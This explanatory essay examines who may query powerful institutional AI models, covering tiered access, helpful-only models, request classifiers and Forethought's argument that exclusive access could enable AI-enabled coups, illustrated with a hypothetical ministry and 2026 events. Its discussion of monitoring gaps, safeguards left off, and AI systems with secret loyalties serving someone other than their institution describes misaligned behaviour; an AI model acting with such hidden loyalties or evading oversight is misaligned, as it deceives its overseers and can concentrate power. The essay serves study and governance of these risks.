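# Controlling who may ask what of a powerful institutional AI model

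## What it means to control who may ask a model what

Access control is the branch of computer security that determines who may use a system and for what. For most of its history, it has dealt with files and databases, for example by determining whether a clerk may open a folder. Access to large AI models is harder to control. A model such as Claude or ChatGPT answers requests in ordinary language, and the people who run it can decide who may send requests, which version of the model receives them, and which records the model may read while answering.

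An *institutional model* is an AI model, held by a government body or company, with abilities or data that outsiders lack. A *query* is any request that makes the model search, infer or generate an answer, whether it comes from a person or from software. *Privileged access* is permission to ask what others may not, or to use a stronger or less restricted version of the model. The worry is that someone who can ask such a model anything, with nobody watching, has an advantage over everyone who can't.

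### Abilities and data

Some institutional models can do things that no public model can. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it had no plans to release. According to Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, staff used it heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work (tasks with many steps that a model carries out by itself). The size of its lead depends on the measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), noted that Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, against 50.3 for Mythos 5, then the company's top named model, but was only about a month of progress ahead on a capability index.

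By November, the gap between the companies' unreleased and public models seemed wider. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and that staff were debating whether to keep future models internal. By then, an unreleased research version of Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years.

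Until recently such leads were mostly temporary. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put the period of internal use at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They think companies may become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors could benefit. Companies can also release a model to only some customers. Roytburg and Nolan reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) that in June 2026 OpenAI let customers use GPT-5.6 only after the US government had cleared them.

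Data gives an institution a different kind of lead. A ministry could take an ordinary model, which anybody can download, and connect it to tax returns or police records. Outsiders with the same model could not get the same answers, so it helps to think of the whole system and not the model alone. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the research organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) count the databases that a model searches and the prompts that steer it as parts of the AI system.

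An invented case will make the data side concrete. The interior ministry of a mid-sized democracy runs a model that reads tax, police and personnel files. Over a few months, people in the ministry put five questions to it:

- Summarise this year's grant applications.
- List the unpatched security flaws in the voter register.
- Find legislators with hidden debts.
- Predict which police officers would refuse an unlawful order.
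- Find legal ways to postpone the election.

### Questions, weights, training and actions

Control over questions is easy to confuse with other kinds of control over the same model.

The *weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, with no approval step and no log, so every rule about who may ask what depends on preventing such copying. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Acharya and Delaney) describes internal models as targets for theft, misuse and sabotage. Of these, only misuse is mainly a matter of who asks what.

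Control over *training* determines who may change the model. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, can produce a copy that answers requests the original refused. Stix and colleagues note that some organisations appear to let staff fine-tune their own versions, which are hard to track. If the ministry's rules name only one model, they may not cover a department's private variant of it.

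Controls can also limit the *actions* a model may take, such as reading files, changing code, running commands and sending messages. These limits contain the damage a model can do, but they do little to restrict what its user learns. If the ministry barred its model from sending e-mail, an official could still ask it which legislators are in debt and write the e-mail himself. In practice, restricting who can use a model can also be part of the response to problems with its actions. In July 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks because of its behaviour, then restored limited access, as Tarre reported in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026).

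Delaney and colleagues separate these in the reports they want companies to write. The reports would give separate counts of the staff who can query a model, fine-tune it and reach its weights, and would state under another heading whether the model can run commands or alter code. These categories can overlap. A *system prompt* is a standing instruction that precedes every request, and Stix and colleagues point out that an employee free to write it could tell the model always to act in that employee's own interest. Writing a system prompt is formally just sending the model more text, but its effect is closer to retraining.

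### How a question differs from a lookup

Institutions' existing database access rules may not suit a model, because they depend on how database lookups work. A lookup returns the rows that match a condition, such as all tax debts above a certain sum. The asker must know which table to search and what to look for, and the answer contains only what somebody entered, or sums and counts of it. An administrator can therefore write rules in terms of the records, such as letting tax staff open the tax table and police staff the police table.

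A model can retrieve, infer and advise in a single answer. If someone asks about the legislators, for example, it can retrieve tax debts, company filings and the legislators' public declarations of their interests. If a legislator's husband owns a firm that owes tax and her declaration omits the firm, the model can infer that she has probably concealed a debt, even though no file contains that conclusion. If the question's wording invites advice, the same answer may also identify which legislator faces a close re-election and would give way most easily under pressure.

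A rule about which tables a model may read controls only what the model retrieves. Blocking the tax files entirely makes the model useless to the tax office, but allowing access to them doesn't limit what the model concludes. Inference also adds a risk of error. A lookup is usually wrong only when the record is wrong, whereas a model can read accurate records and still name the wrong officer as disloyal. The officer may lose a posting as a result without ever learning why.

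### The path of a query

Suppose an analyst in the ministry's network-security office sends the question about the voter register. In a well-run system, her query passes through eight steps, and each of the usual controls acts at one or two of them.

1. **Identity.** The analyst logs in, and the system checks that she is who she claims to be. A shared password spoils everything downstream, because no later record can then name a person.
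2. **Role.** The system looks up her post. She works in network security and has no business with personnel files. Tiered access, which gives different staff different permissions, starts here.
3. **Stated purpose.** She writes down why she is asking: to fix the flaws before the spring election. *Purpose limitation*, the rule that people may use data or a system only for the ends stated when they got access, needs this entry to have anything to compare.
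4. **Approval.** Someone, or some program, sorts the query by sensitivity. A routine query goes straight through. A *sensitive query* is one that the rules single out for extra approval or review. It may have to wait for *prior approval*, and under *multi-party approval* at least two people have to agree.
5. **Model version and data.** The system selects a model, stronger or weaker, with or without its guardrails, and opens certain records to it. Purpose limitation acts here a second time. The analyst needs the register's software inventory and does not need the voters' names, so the names stay shut.
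6. **Answer.** The model produces the list or refuses. Filters, which are separate programs that read requests and answers, may block either.
7. **Log.** The system writes to the *query log* who asked what, when, why and with what result.
8. **Audit.** Some weeks later a person other than the analyst checks logged queries against the rules.

Controls that act before the sixth step can prevent an answer. An audit comes after the analyst has read the list, so it can only help punish misuse or deter it in future.

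The steps also depend on one another, as a case at Anthropic shows. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's blocking filters against biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on traffic through the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations. A setting that Anthropic meant for internal use only had switched off both the blocking and the logging. One mistake at the fifth step therefore disabled the sixth and seventh, and left little for an auditor to review. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has since said it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

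### Why some of the five questions are hard to classify

The fourth step assumes that somebody can tell a sensitive query from a routine one. This is easy for the grant applications if the model reads nothing else. The work is ordinary, the applicants expect officials to read what they sent, and no plausible use of a summary hurts anyone much. If the model also consults the applicants' police files, the same wording no longer shows that a query is routine.

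A request for a list of flaws in the voter register is hard to judge because the words are the same whether the asker wants to fix the register or break into it. The difference lies in the asker's job and what happens to the list afterwards. A classifier given only the text can't tell the two cases apart, but it has a fair chance if it is also given the asker's role and purpose, provided the stated purpose is true.

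The question about legislators is easy to flag because it names a group of political office-holders and draws on their tax affairs. Deciding whether to allow it is harder, since an anti-corruption unit with an open case might properly ask something very similar.

The question about police officers is the easiest to forbid as phrased, but an official can reword it. He can ask which officers have a record of disputing instructions, or who would suit a posting that demands strict discipline. Personnel departments ask such questions every week, using the same files. The sensitive parts are the prediction and its use, and the list of records opened shows neither.

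The query about postponing the election is the difficult case. The answer can come entirely from published law, so no rule about data applies to it, and a public model might well answer it too. Officials planning for a flood or an epidemic have good reason to ask. The ministry's model might give a better answer, because a stronger model could find a combination of emergency powers and court deadlines that a weaker one misses. That ability is its only advantage here, and the only grounds for treating the query as sensitive are its subject and the person asking.

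### Models without guardrails

So far the model itself has been one more safeguard, because it may refuse a request. Companies train their public models to refuse certain requests, and they add filters. They also keep versions without that training. A *guardrail-free model*, which companies call "helpful-only", is trained to help with any request. Stix and colleagues define it as one that always complies, even with harmful requests, and they describe experiments with such models as current industry practice.

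Developers have sound reasons for having helpful-only versions of a model. A tester who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon learns little if the model refuses. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model helped people write virology protocols, and tested such versions on influence operations to measure their raw ability.

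"Without guardrails" covers several different conditions, though. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a non-profit's grading of AI companies, contains a survey question with five levels of access for outside testers:

| Level of access | What changes |
|---|---|
| Normal filters | The tester sees what users see |
| Filters disabled | The model may still refuse by training |
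| Helpful-only or base model | No filters and no training in harmlessness |
| Fine-tuning without safety checks | The tester can alter the model |
| Internal activations or weights | The tester can read or change its inner workings |

The contractors on Anthropic's feedback platforms had access to a model with its filters off. This was less access than a helpful-only model would have given them, but much more than the company intended. Google DeepMind reported giving outside testers a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro with filters disabled, while two other companies reported giving them helpful-only or base models.

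There is less evidence about access inside the companies. In the institute's earlier survey, *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), two companies said they restrict helpful-only models to staff who apply with a legitimate research need, and only for a limited time. One also said it logs all internal inputs and outputs and keeps them for at least 30 days. The companies gave these answers by ticking options on a list, and the answers don't show how many people have such access at any moment. Delaney and colleagues therefore want companies to report that number to regulators.

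### Tiers of access

The restriction on helpful-only models is a simple case of tiered internal access, in which different people inside one institution may use different models, or the same model under different conditions. Stix and colleagues consider three groups who might have access to an internal model: the whole company, selected teams, or a few individuals such as the leadership. AI systems may also be users.

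Giving fewer people access to a model does not always make the arrangement safer, according to the primer. Opening it only to selected teams lowers the risk of careless or malicious use, but it also leaves fewer people who know what the model can do and what others do with it. If only a handful of leaders can use the model, the primer predicts limited accountability and almost no meaningful oversight.

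Their proposal tries to address this by dividing the work. An internal team tests each new model before staff may use it and builds the technical restrictions. A separate board, preferably of outside experts, decides whether the company may use the model internally at all and writes a policy on who may use it and for what. Security researchers with clearance might get full access, while product and sales staff might get limited access or none. Permissions should narrow as models grow more capable. They also suggest access tokens that expire, caps on the rate of requests, audit logs, and multi-party authorisation based on the dual controls on nuclear weapons.

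The April 2025 primer cited evidence that companies were not monitoring internal use at all. That has at least partly changed. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that a monitoring model reviews the full conversations of all its standard internal coding agents.

In the ministry, a tier would keep the grants clerk away from the police files, and it could reserve any guardrail-free version for a few investigators. But tiers control who can use which version of the model, and a policy describes permitted uses only in broad terms. Once cleared for the top tier, the minister's chief of staff could send all five questions, and the tier would treat the request for grant summaries the same as the request for the list of officers.

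## The argument that privileged access concentrates power

If the minister's chief of staff can send all five questions, he will learn things that nobody outside the ministry can find out. How much power that gives him is harder to say. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest case for worrying about it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy. The report examines how a very small group, or even one person, might use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy.

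They use the word "coup" broadly. In a military coup, part of the army seizes the government. In an executive coup, a leader already in office removes the checks on his power one by one, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. The AI they have in mind is better than the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as hacking, strategic planning and persuasion. No model was that capable when the report came out in April 2025.

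### Exclusive access and the two kinds of loyalty

Forethought names three things that would make such coups easier. Two of them concern whom AI systems obey once governments and armies rely on them. With *singular loyalty*, the systems that have replaced soldiers or civil servants openly obey one leader. With *secret loyalty*, they appear to serve the institution while working for someone else, such as the head of the company that built them. Rules about who may ask what don't address either problem directly, because both come from what the systems' makers trained them to do.

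The third is *exclusive access*, which means that a few people can use far more capable AI than everyone else. It requires no robot soldiers and no automated civil service. The argument about it has four premises:

1. A capable enough model can supply planning, hacking or persuasion that once needed many cooperating people.
2. Only a few people can use the strongest versions.
3. Leaders of companies and governments can demand access for themselves, without monitoring.
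4. They can turn the model's answers into power.

If all four hold, those few people could gain enough advantage to seize power, or to weaken the limits on the power they already have. The argument depends on the gap between them and everyone else. Forethought accepts that if everyone had the same abilities, taking over a country would still be hard, because different groups could keep each other in check.

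### Work that once needed many people

Each additional person a plan needs is another person who could stop it. Suppose everyone asked to join an unlawful scheme has a one-in-twenty chance of refusing or telling someone, independently of the others. A scheme that needs forty people then has about a 13 per cent chance of avoiding any refusal or leak (0.95^40), compared with about 81 per cent for one that needs four. These figures are invented, and real people take cues from one another, but a smaller scheme would still be safer for the schemers.

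A ministry's chief of staff who wanted to find a way to postpone an election would today have to consult constitutional lawyers, and one of them might call a newspaper. A model could do the lawyers' work without anyone else hearing of it. Forethought makes the same point about weapons research, which AI might one day carry out with no human staff to blow the whistle. AI could also do a very large amount of work. Forethought estimates that if AI systems need no more computation than a human brain by 2030, a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies at once.

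Of the three skills, hacking has the strongest evidence that models can do the work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that finds security flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades in software already tested by human experts and automated tools. Someone who wanted to get into the voter register would once have needed a skilled team to find such flaws.

There is less evidence about persuasion. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson recalled an experiment on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. An AI system researched each person's background, wrote a tailored reply, and scored near the top of the range for human commenters. Davidson was speaking from memory, and the interviewer, Daniel Filan, expected that the study would never be published because it had broken the forum's rules. Persuading a stranger on one topic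 is also very different from persuading a parliament to give up its powers.

Davidson expected planning to come later than coding or mathematics. A program either runs or fails, so a developer can train a model on thousands of automatically marked attempts. A political plan plays out over months among people who react to it, so nobody can mark it as quickly. The timing matters to the argument because planning is the skill an AI would need to replace a leader's inner circle of advisers.

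### How few people have the strongest versions

Forethought predicted in 2025 that access would narrow in two ways. There would be fewer leading developers, because training costs were rising, AI that speeds up AI research could let one company get far ahead, and governments might merge projects for security. Fewer people inside each developer would also have full access, because companies would restrict dangerous abilities and AI, once it could do AI research, would replace the human researchers who now need the best models.

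The events of 2026 partly test this argument. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave a version to selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, so that they could repair their own systems. Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that a small group in a private online forum got into the model without permission on the day Anthropic announced the limited release.

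Later in April Anthropic proposed to add about 70 organisations, for a total of around 120, and the White House objected. AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had security concerns and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the new organisations without hindering the government's own use. Anthropic said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* that computing power was "not a constraint".

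By then the government was seeking wider access for itself. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that agencies wanted to join the programme while the Pentagon was in court with the company. On the day the objection became public, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies adopt Mythos. Agencies had respectable reasons to want the model. The Department of Energy, for example, has to worry about attacks on the power grid. Still, the administration sought the model for its own agencies while opposing access for others.

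The government's role grew in June. Louise Marie Hurel sets out the sequence in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI. On 2 June an executive order created a voluntary scheme for the government to see new models before any other partner. Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos the same day, and a week later it launched Fable 5, a version for general use. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the new Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers because it saw no simple way to comply.

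Two weeks later the government partly relented and let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Albergotti and Smith (2026) in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On the same day, OpenAI began the government-cleared release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

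In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that, according to two people familiar with the matter, the administration was now choosing which companies and other bodies could use the latest models. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, now needed government approval, though the White House called participation voluntary.

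The rules remained unclear after the June decision. DW noted that the administration had not revealed how it would vet organisations or on what grounds. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described a "trusted partner" programme for early access that companies were eager to join but did not know how to qualify for. The government had finished its framework for testing new models in August but had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

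These events only partly support the premise. Fifty or a hundred organisations are many more than the handful of people in Forethought's scenarios, and most of them wanted to use the model to repair their own software. The general public also got access soon afterwards, as Anthropic had put Fable 5.2 on general release by November. Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with different safeguards.

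Models that companies never release are better evidence for this argument. In November 2026, Axios reported on stronger models that only people inside Anthropic and OpenAI could use. If the companies never release future models, the number of people with access will depend on decisions that outsiders may never hear about.

The year also showed that choosing who gets access is itself a power. An official who approves a partner list can reward a friendly company with early access, or leave a critic exposed to attackers for longer, even if he never queries the model. Hurel points out that being a named partner is commercially valuable, and that a company negotiating alone has little leverage to resist a government's requests.

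### Whether leaders can avoid monitoring

Forethought argues for this premise from the authority that leaders hold. A chief executive could ask for unrestricted, unlogged use of the best model, saying that monitoring slows work down or creates records that could be used in a lawsuit. A head of state could cite national security. The staff who would have to refuse the request work for the person making it. Leaders also influence who gets computing power, so a leader with the same model as everyone else could run a thousand times as many copies of it.

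In the AXRP interview, Davidson said that companies would have exclusive access by default because they build the models, while a head of state would have to intervene heavily in development to get it. The June directive showed that a government can intervene heavily and quickly, since one letter stopped Anthropic's foreign staff from using the company's own product.

There is much less direct evidence of unmonitored use by leaders. The executive order gives the government early access to models for security testing, and a secret threshold determines which models qualify. Hurel contrasts this with European law, under which the EU's AI Office may also demand access, but on published grounds. Testing models under secret rules leaves a gap in accountability, but it differs from a president questioning a model with logging turned off.

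Two companies told the Future of Life Institute that they limit guardrail-free models, which is some evidence against the premise. Their answers do not show whether the rules would hold if the chief executive asked for an exception. The premise depends on a prediction about how subordinates behave under pressure. The prediction is reasonable, but the sources contain no case of it happening with an AI model.

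### From answers to power

Forethought describes several ways exclusive access could lead to a coup. A group could use AI to design weapons and build them in secret, or to hack into armed forces that already depend on autonomous machines. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so controlling a fraction of the forces might be enough. A head of state could also use the model in ordinary politics to win elections by large margins, choose allies, find gaps in the constitution and target opponents with rarely enforced laws.

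One use of privileged access, looking up information about political opponents, needs no advanced technology. In 1976 a US Senate committee chaired by Frank Church, which had investigated the intelligence agencies, reported that presidents of both parties had used the FBI to collect political information. One method was the *name check*, in which the Bureau searched its existing files for information on a named person. Lyndon Johnson asked for name checks on his critics and on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in the 1964 election. Franklin Roosevelt's White House had earlier asked the Bureau to file the names of people who sent telegrams opposing his defence policy.

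A name check closely resembles the ministry's question about legislators with hidden debts. In both cases, the asker holds high office, the records already exist, and the people in them don't know that anyone is looking. The committee found that several elected leaders in a democracy had asked such questions, which answers the doubt about whether they would. A leader doesn't have to be planning a coup to want this information.

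The findings are weaker evidence that the answers brought power. Johnson won in 1964 with about 61 per cent of the vote and would surely have won without a file search on Goldwater's staff. The search also had to go through the Bureau, where employees wrote down the requests, which is partly how a Senate committee could read about them years later. An aide with direct access to a model could ask alone and learn more than the files contain, because a model can infer, for example, a hidden debt that no investigator recorded.

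When Filan asked whether a leader could carry out an executive coup through exclusive access alone, Davidson conceded that this was "a lot less clear" than a coup through singular loyalty. He said the most obvious use of the model would be to get advice on placing loyal AI systems throughout the army and the government. A coup without that step would need something like automated factories producing new weapons very quickly, which requires strong assumptions about what superintelligent AI can do.

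Exclusive access therefore looks more dangerous as an aid to other methods of gaining power than as a method by itself. Davidson described executive coups as long struggles between a leader and the institutions that resist him, and gave Venezuela and Hungary as examples of democracies that gradually lost their checks on executive power. In a long struggle, the side with better advice and information at each stage gains something even if no single answer from the model is decisive.

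### Somebody still has to act on the answer

The most natural objection is that a model's answer has no effect until people act on it. Davidson himself offered a version of this when Filan asked why arms manufacturers don't stage coups. He replied that they make the weapons, but soldiers have to use them, and the army has trained those soldiers to respect the law. A company would also need its competitors to join in, because armies buy from several suppliers.

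The strength of this objection depends on what the minister asks the model. Postponing the election takes many people, including judges, election officials and police, any of whom can refuse. Using a legislator's hidden debt takes one aide and one conversation. Using a list of officers who would refuse an unlawful order falls somewhere in between. Before giving any such order, the minister could transfer those officers to remote posts one at a time through ordinary personnel decisions, and the clerks who process the transfers would see nothing unusual.

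A coup may also need fewer people than one would expect. Davidson relied on Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side. Plotters with a tenth of the army can succeed if they convince everyone else that the outcome is settled, which is why they seize radio stations. A group with much better hacking tools than its opponents could create the same impression by breaking into military communications.

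Forethought's fuller reply is that AI will eventually replace the soldiers and clerks as well. That may be right, but it relies on a separate concern, singular loyalty. Someone who worries only about exclusive access has to accept that, for now, large, visible abuses need many people's cooperation, unlike small, quiet ones, which outsiders are also least likely to notice.

### Rivals catch up

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting a model works only briefly. It cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. On that basis, it expects an open equivalent of Mythos within a year.

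The overall gap has since looked smaller. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. The research group Epoch AI estimated a longer lag of six to seven months in hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

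These figures are a serious objection to the argument, because a lead of a few months gives little time to build a secret army. But they leave out part of the lead, because they compare open models with closed ones that the public can buy, and companies use their models internally before selling them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks. Adding that to Raschka's three months gives insiders a lead of four to five months over anyone who relies on open models, and longer if a company never releases its best model.

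A few months of privileged access can also be enough to concentrate power. A list of flaws in the voter register is most useful in the weeks before a vote, and it won't affect the result if the opposition can produce the same list by the following spring. Forethought adds that if AI speeds up AI research, a delay that once meant a small difference in ability could mean an enormous one. The leader could then use its advantage to buy more chips, sabotage competitors or lobby for restrictions on them.

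Open models narrow the gap in ability but not in data, so they hardly reduce the ministry's lead, which comes from its files.

### When restriction is the safer choice

There is also a good case for keeping some models away from most people. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because criminals could use it to break into hospitals and banks as easily as defenders could use it to protect them. On this view, preventing misuse requires accepting narrow access. Giving everyone the strongest model, to restrain the few who would otherwise control it, would also arm many people who might misuse it.

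In the AXRP interview, Davidson ranked coups as a more important danger than terrorist attacks using AI-designed germs, though he said he had not studied the comparison in depth. He argued that very few people want to kill everyone, and most powerful people have an interest in stopping them. Many people want more power, and some of them will control advanced AI without having to steal it. A group that seized a country might also hold it for a very long time. His ranking partly depends on defences against germs arriving in time, and someone less confident about that could reasonably reverse it.

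The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but thinks governments should focus on repairing software faster, since equally capable models will spread anyway. This approach works best against hacking, because a repaired flaw is useless to every attacker. It does little about a model that helps a leader plan or persuade, because there is no comparable flaw to repair.

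Forethought compares two risks directly. *Coup risk* is the chance that a small group uses a dangerous ability to seize power. *Proliferation risk* is the chance that the ability reaches terrorists or hostile states. Both depend on how many people hold it:

| Who has access | Coup risk | Proliferation risk |
|---|---|---|
| One person or group | Very high, since nobody else can match or check the holder | Low, if security is good |
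| A few independent, trusted holders | Lower, since they can watch and counter each other | Somewhat higher, with more places to leak from |
| Many people, or the public | Lowest, since no small group has a lead | Highest, since attackers have the ability too |
| Nobody | Low while the safeguards hold | Low while the safeguards hold |

Withholding an ability from every user is less safe than it looks. If a company trains its model to refuse all help with hacking, anyone who can get around the safeguards becomes the only person with that help. The person best placed to do so is a senior insider with access to a version without guardrails.

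Forethought strongly advises against giving a single holder exclusive access to an AI ability, and says the number of holders should otherwise depend on the ability. Most abilities can go to everyone with negligible risk. Strategic advice should usually be widely available, because it is dangerous mainly when only one holder has it. Weapons research should not be widely available, but several government bodies should oversee it. Hacking tools should go first to the people who protect critical systems, which is roughly what Project Glasswing did. Someone can therefore fully accept the argument against exclusive access and still think Anthropic was right to limit Mythos Preview.

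However, counting holders can mislead because it assumes that they are independent, so that each could resist if another abused its access. After June 2026, more than 100 institutions could use Mythos 5, but they all had it by permission of the same government, whose order against foreign users had led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone two weeks earlier. If that government abused its own access, it could remove the other institutions' access before they had time to respond.

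Sharing also works much better for abilities than for data. A government can give a hacking model to a hundred companies, but it can't give them its citizens' tax and police records without harming the people the sharing is meant to protect. Giving a second trusted body, such as a parliamentary committee, the same access as the ministry would let two groups of officials look up legislators' debts instead of one. When an institution's advantage lies in its records, most of the protection has to come from limits on what its staff may ask.

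## Deciding which questions are sensitive

An institution can classify its staff's questions as sensitive by subject, by the person they concern or by who is asking. Each method identifies some questions that the others miss, but institutions usually apply all of them to one question at a time. Researchers who studied statistical databases in the 1970s found this to be a serious weakness, because someone can combine several permitted answers to work out a forbidden one.

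### Sorting by subject

A rule about subjects is the easiest to automate, because a program can apply it to the text of the question. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model it sells to the general public. Smaller AI systems that label text, called *classifiers*, check every request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they look for offensive hacking techniques, much of the biology that could be used for either medicine or weapons, and a few tasks involved in building large AI models. A flagged request normally goes to a less capable model, and the user sees a notice of the switch.

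The limits of a sensitive subject are hard to define. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost every question about biology, because harmful work can look just like useful work. Makers of a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the germ it protects against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a blood-pressure drug, isolated toxic parts of snake venom. In August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules for the classifier that screens questions, with advice from experts, and retrained it. The change cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model instead of Fable 5 by about 85 per cent. Anthropic still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, in case the classifier misjudges a dangerous one.

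A company can define sensitive subjects broadly without interrupting most customers, who never ask about viruses or hacking. At the June launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers, across all subjects, intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. An interior ministry deals with police and elections every day. If it defined those sensitive subjects just as broadly, many of its staff would be waiting for approval.

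Anthropic's list also reflects the dangers a company fears from strangers. The question about flaws in the voter register might set off the hacking classifier, but the questions about legislators' debts, officers' loyalty and the date of an election fall under none of the three subjects.

### Sorting by the person asked about

An institution can also protect particular people by restricting questions about them, whatever the topic. The FBI, for example, has stricter rules for searches about politicians and journalists. The ministry could require approval for any question about a legislator, a judge or a reporter.

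In a database, such a rule can compare each search term with a list of names. This is harder with a model, because an official can ask about "the deputy chair of the budget committee" without naming her. When an official asks about legislators with hidden debts, the names appear only in the answer. The system would therefore also have to check answers, and look for people the model has connected to a protected person, such as the husband whose firm owes tax.

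Someone also has to choose whom to protect. A list of office-holders leaves out an official's former wife and the witness in a case against his friend, both of whom may have as much reason to fear a search. The ministry could add everyone under secret investigation, but the list would then have to be secret too, and an official could find out who is on it by seeing which names require approval.

### Sorting by who is asking

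Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, starts from questions that neither of these methods can settle, such as which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs to know this, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. As with the flaws in the voter register, the wording doesn't show which of them is asking, and the user may lie about their reasons. Wybitul therefore proposes that the system rely on evidence about the user that is hard to fake, such as an identity check or a professional certificate.

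The design works in four steps:

1. Experts divide a field into *content categories*, each with a risk rating.
2. The company decides what proof of identity or training each category requires.
3. While the model writes its answer, a classifier determines which category the answer belongs to.
4. The system compares that category with the user's credentials and responds.

For the biology of germs, Wybitul gives this example:

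| Risk | Example of content | What the user must show |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | Nothing |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method | Identity check |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certificate |

The fourth step depends on how confident the classifier is. If it is confident and the user lacks the certificate, the system refuses and explains which proof the user would need to access the category. If the classifier is unsure, the system can let the model write an answer, then log it in more detail and review it before the user sees it. An identity check costs under two dollars per user. It would do little to show that someone is trustworthy, but it would leave a record for investigators and might deter some people.

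The third step is the technically difficult one, and Wybitul considers three ways to do it. A company could train separate models, some of them without the dangerous knowledge. Attackers can't extract what a model never learned, but the company might have to maintain dozens of versions. It could instead confine knowledge of a subject such as virology to one module inside a single model and monitor whether that module switches on. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid detection would also lose access to the knowledge in it. Nobody had tested this idea when Wybitul proposed it. Finally, the company could use filters that read the finished text. These already exist, but a filter less capable than the model may miss sensitive information in the answer.

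The case for the design is strongest for questions that a system already refuses. Offering verification there leaves honest users no worse off, since they can ignore the offer and accept the refusal as before. Requiring verification for questions that the system now answers does make them worse off. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about germs would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries to a general-purpose model. For comparison, one existing set of filters wrongly refuses about 0.5 per cent.

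A credential shows who somebody is but not why she is asking. A virologist's certificate stays valid even if a criminal group starts paying her. The design would add little inside the ministry, because everybody there already has a verified identity and the minister's chief of staff would hold every credential. Wybitul also acknowledges that tying real names to requests risks surveillance, and that researchers in countries without the right certificates could lose access.

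### One model under two names

Anthropic now sells something close to this design. It offers one underlying model as Fable 5.2 to anyone and as Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations. Both cost the same, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Mythos users get looser safeguards on hacking or biology.

Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 hardly differ outside the guarded subjects. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3 per cent and Fable scored 74.6 per cent. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

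Approved security users don't all get the same access. Since October 2026 they have fallen into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| Tier | Typical work | Who may apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, to test them | Organisations | 75 |
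| Specialized | The same for power grids, flight systems or transfers between banks | Organisations | 25 |

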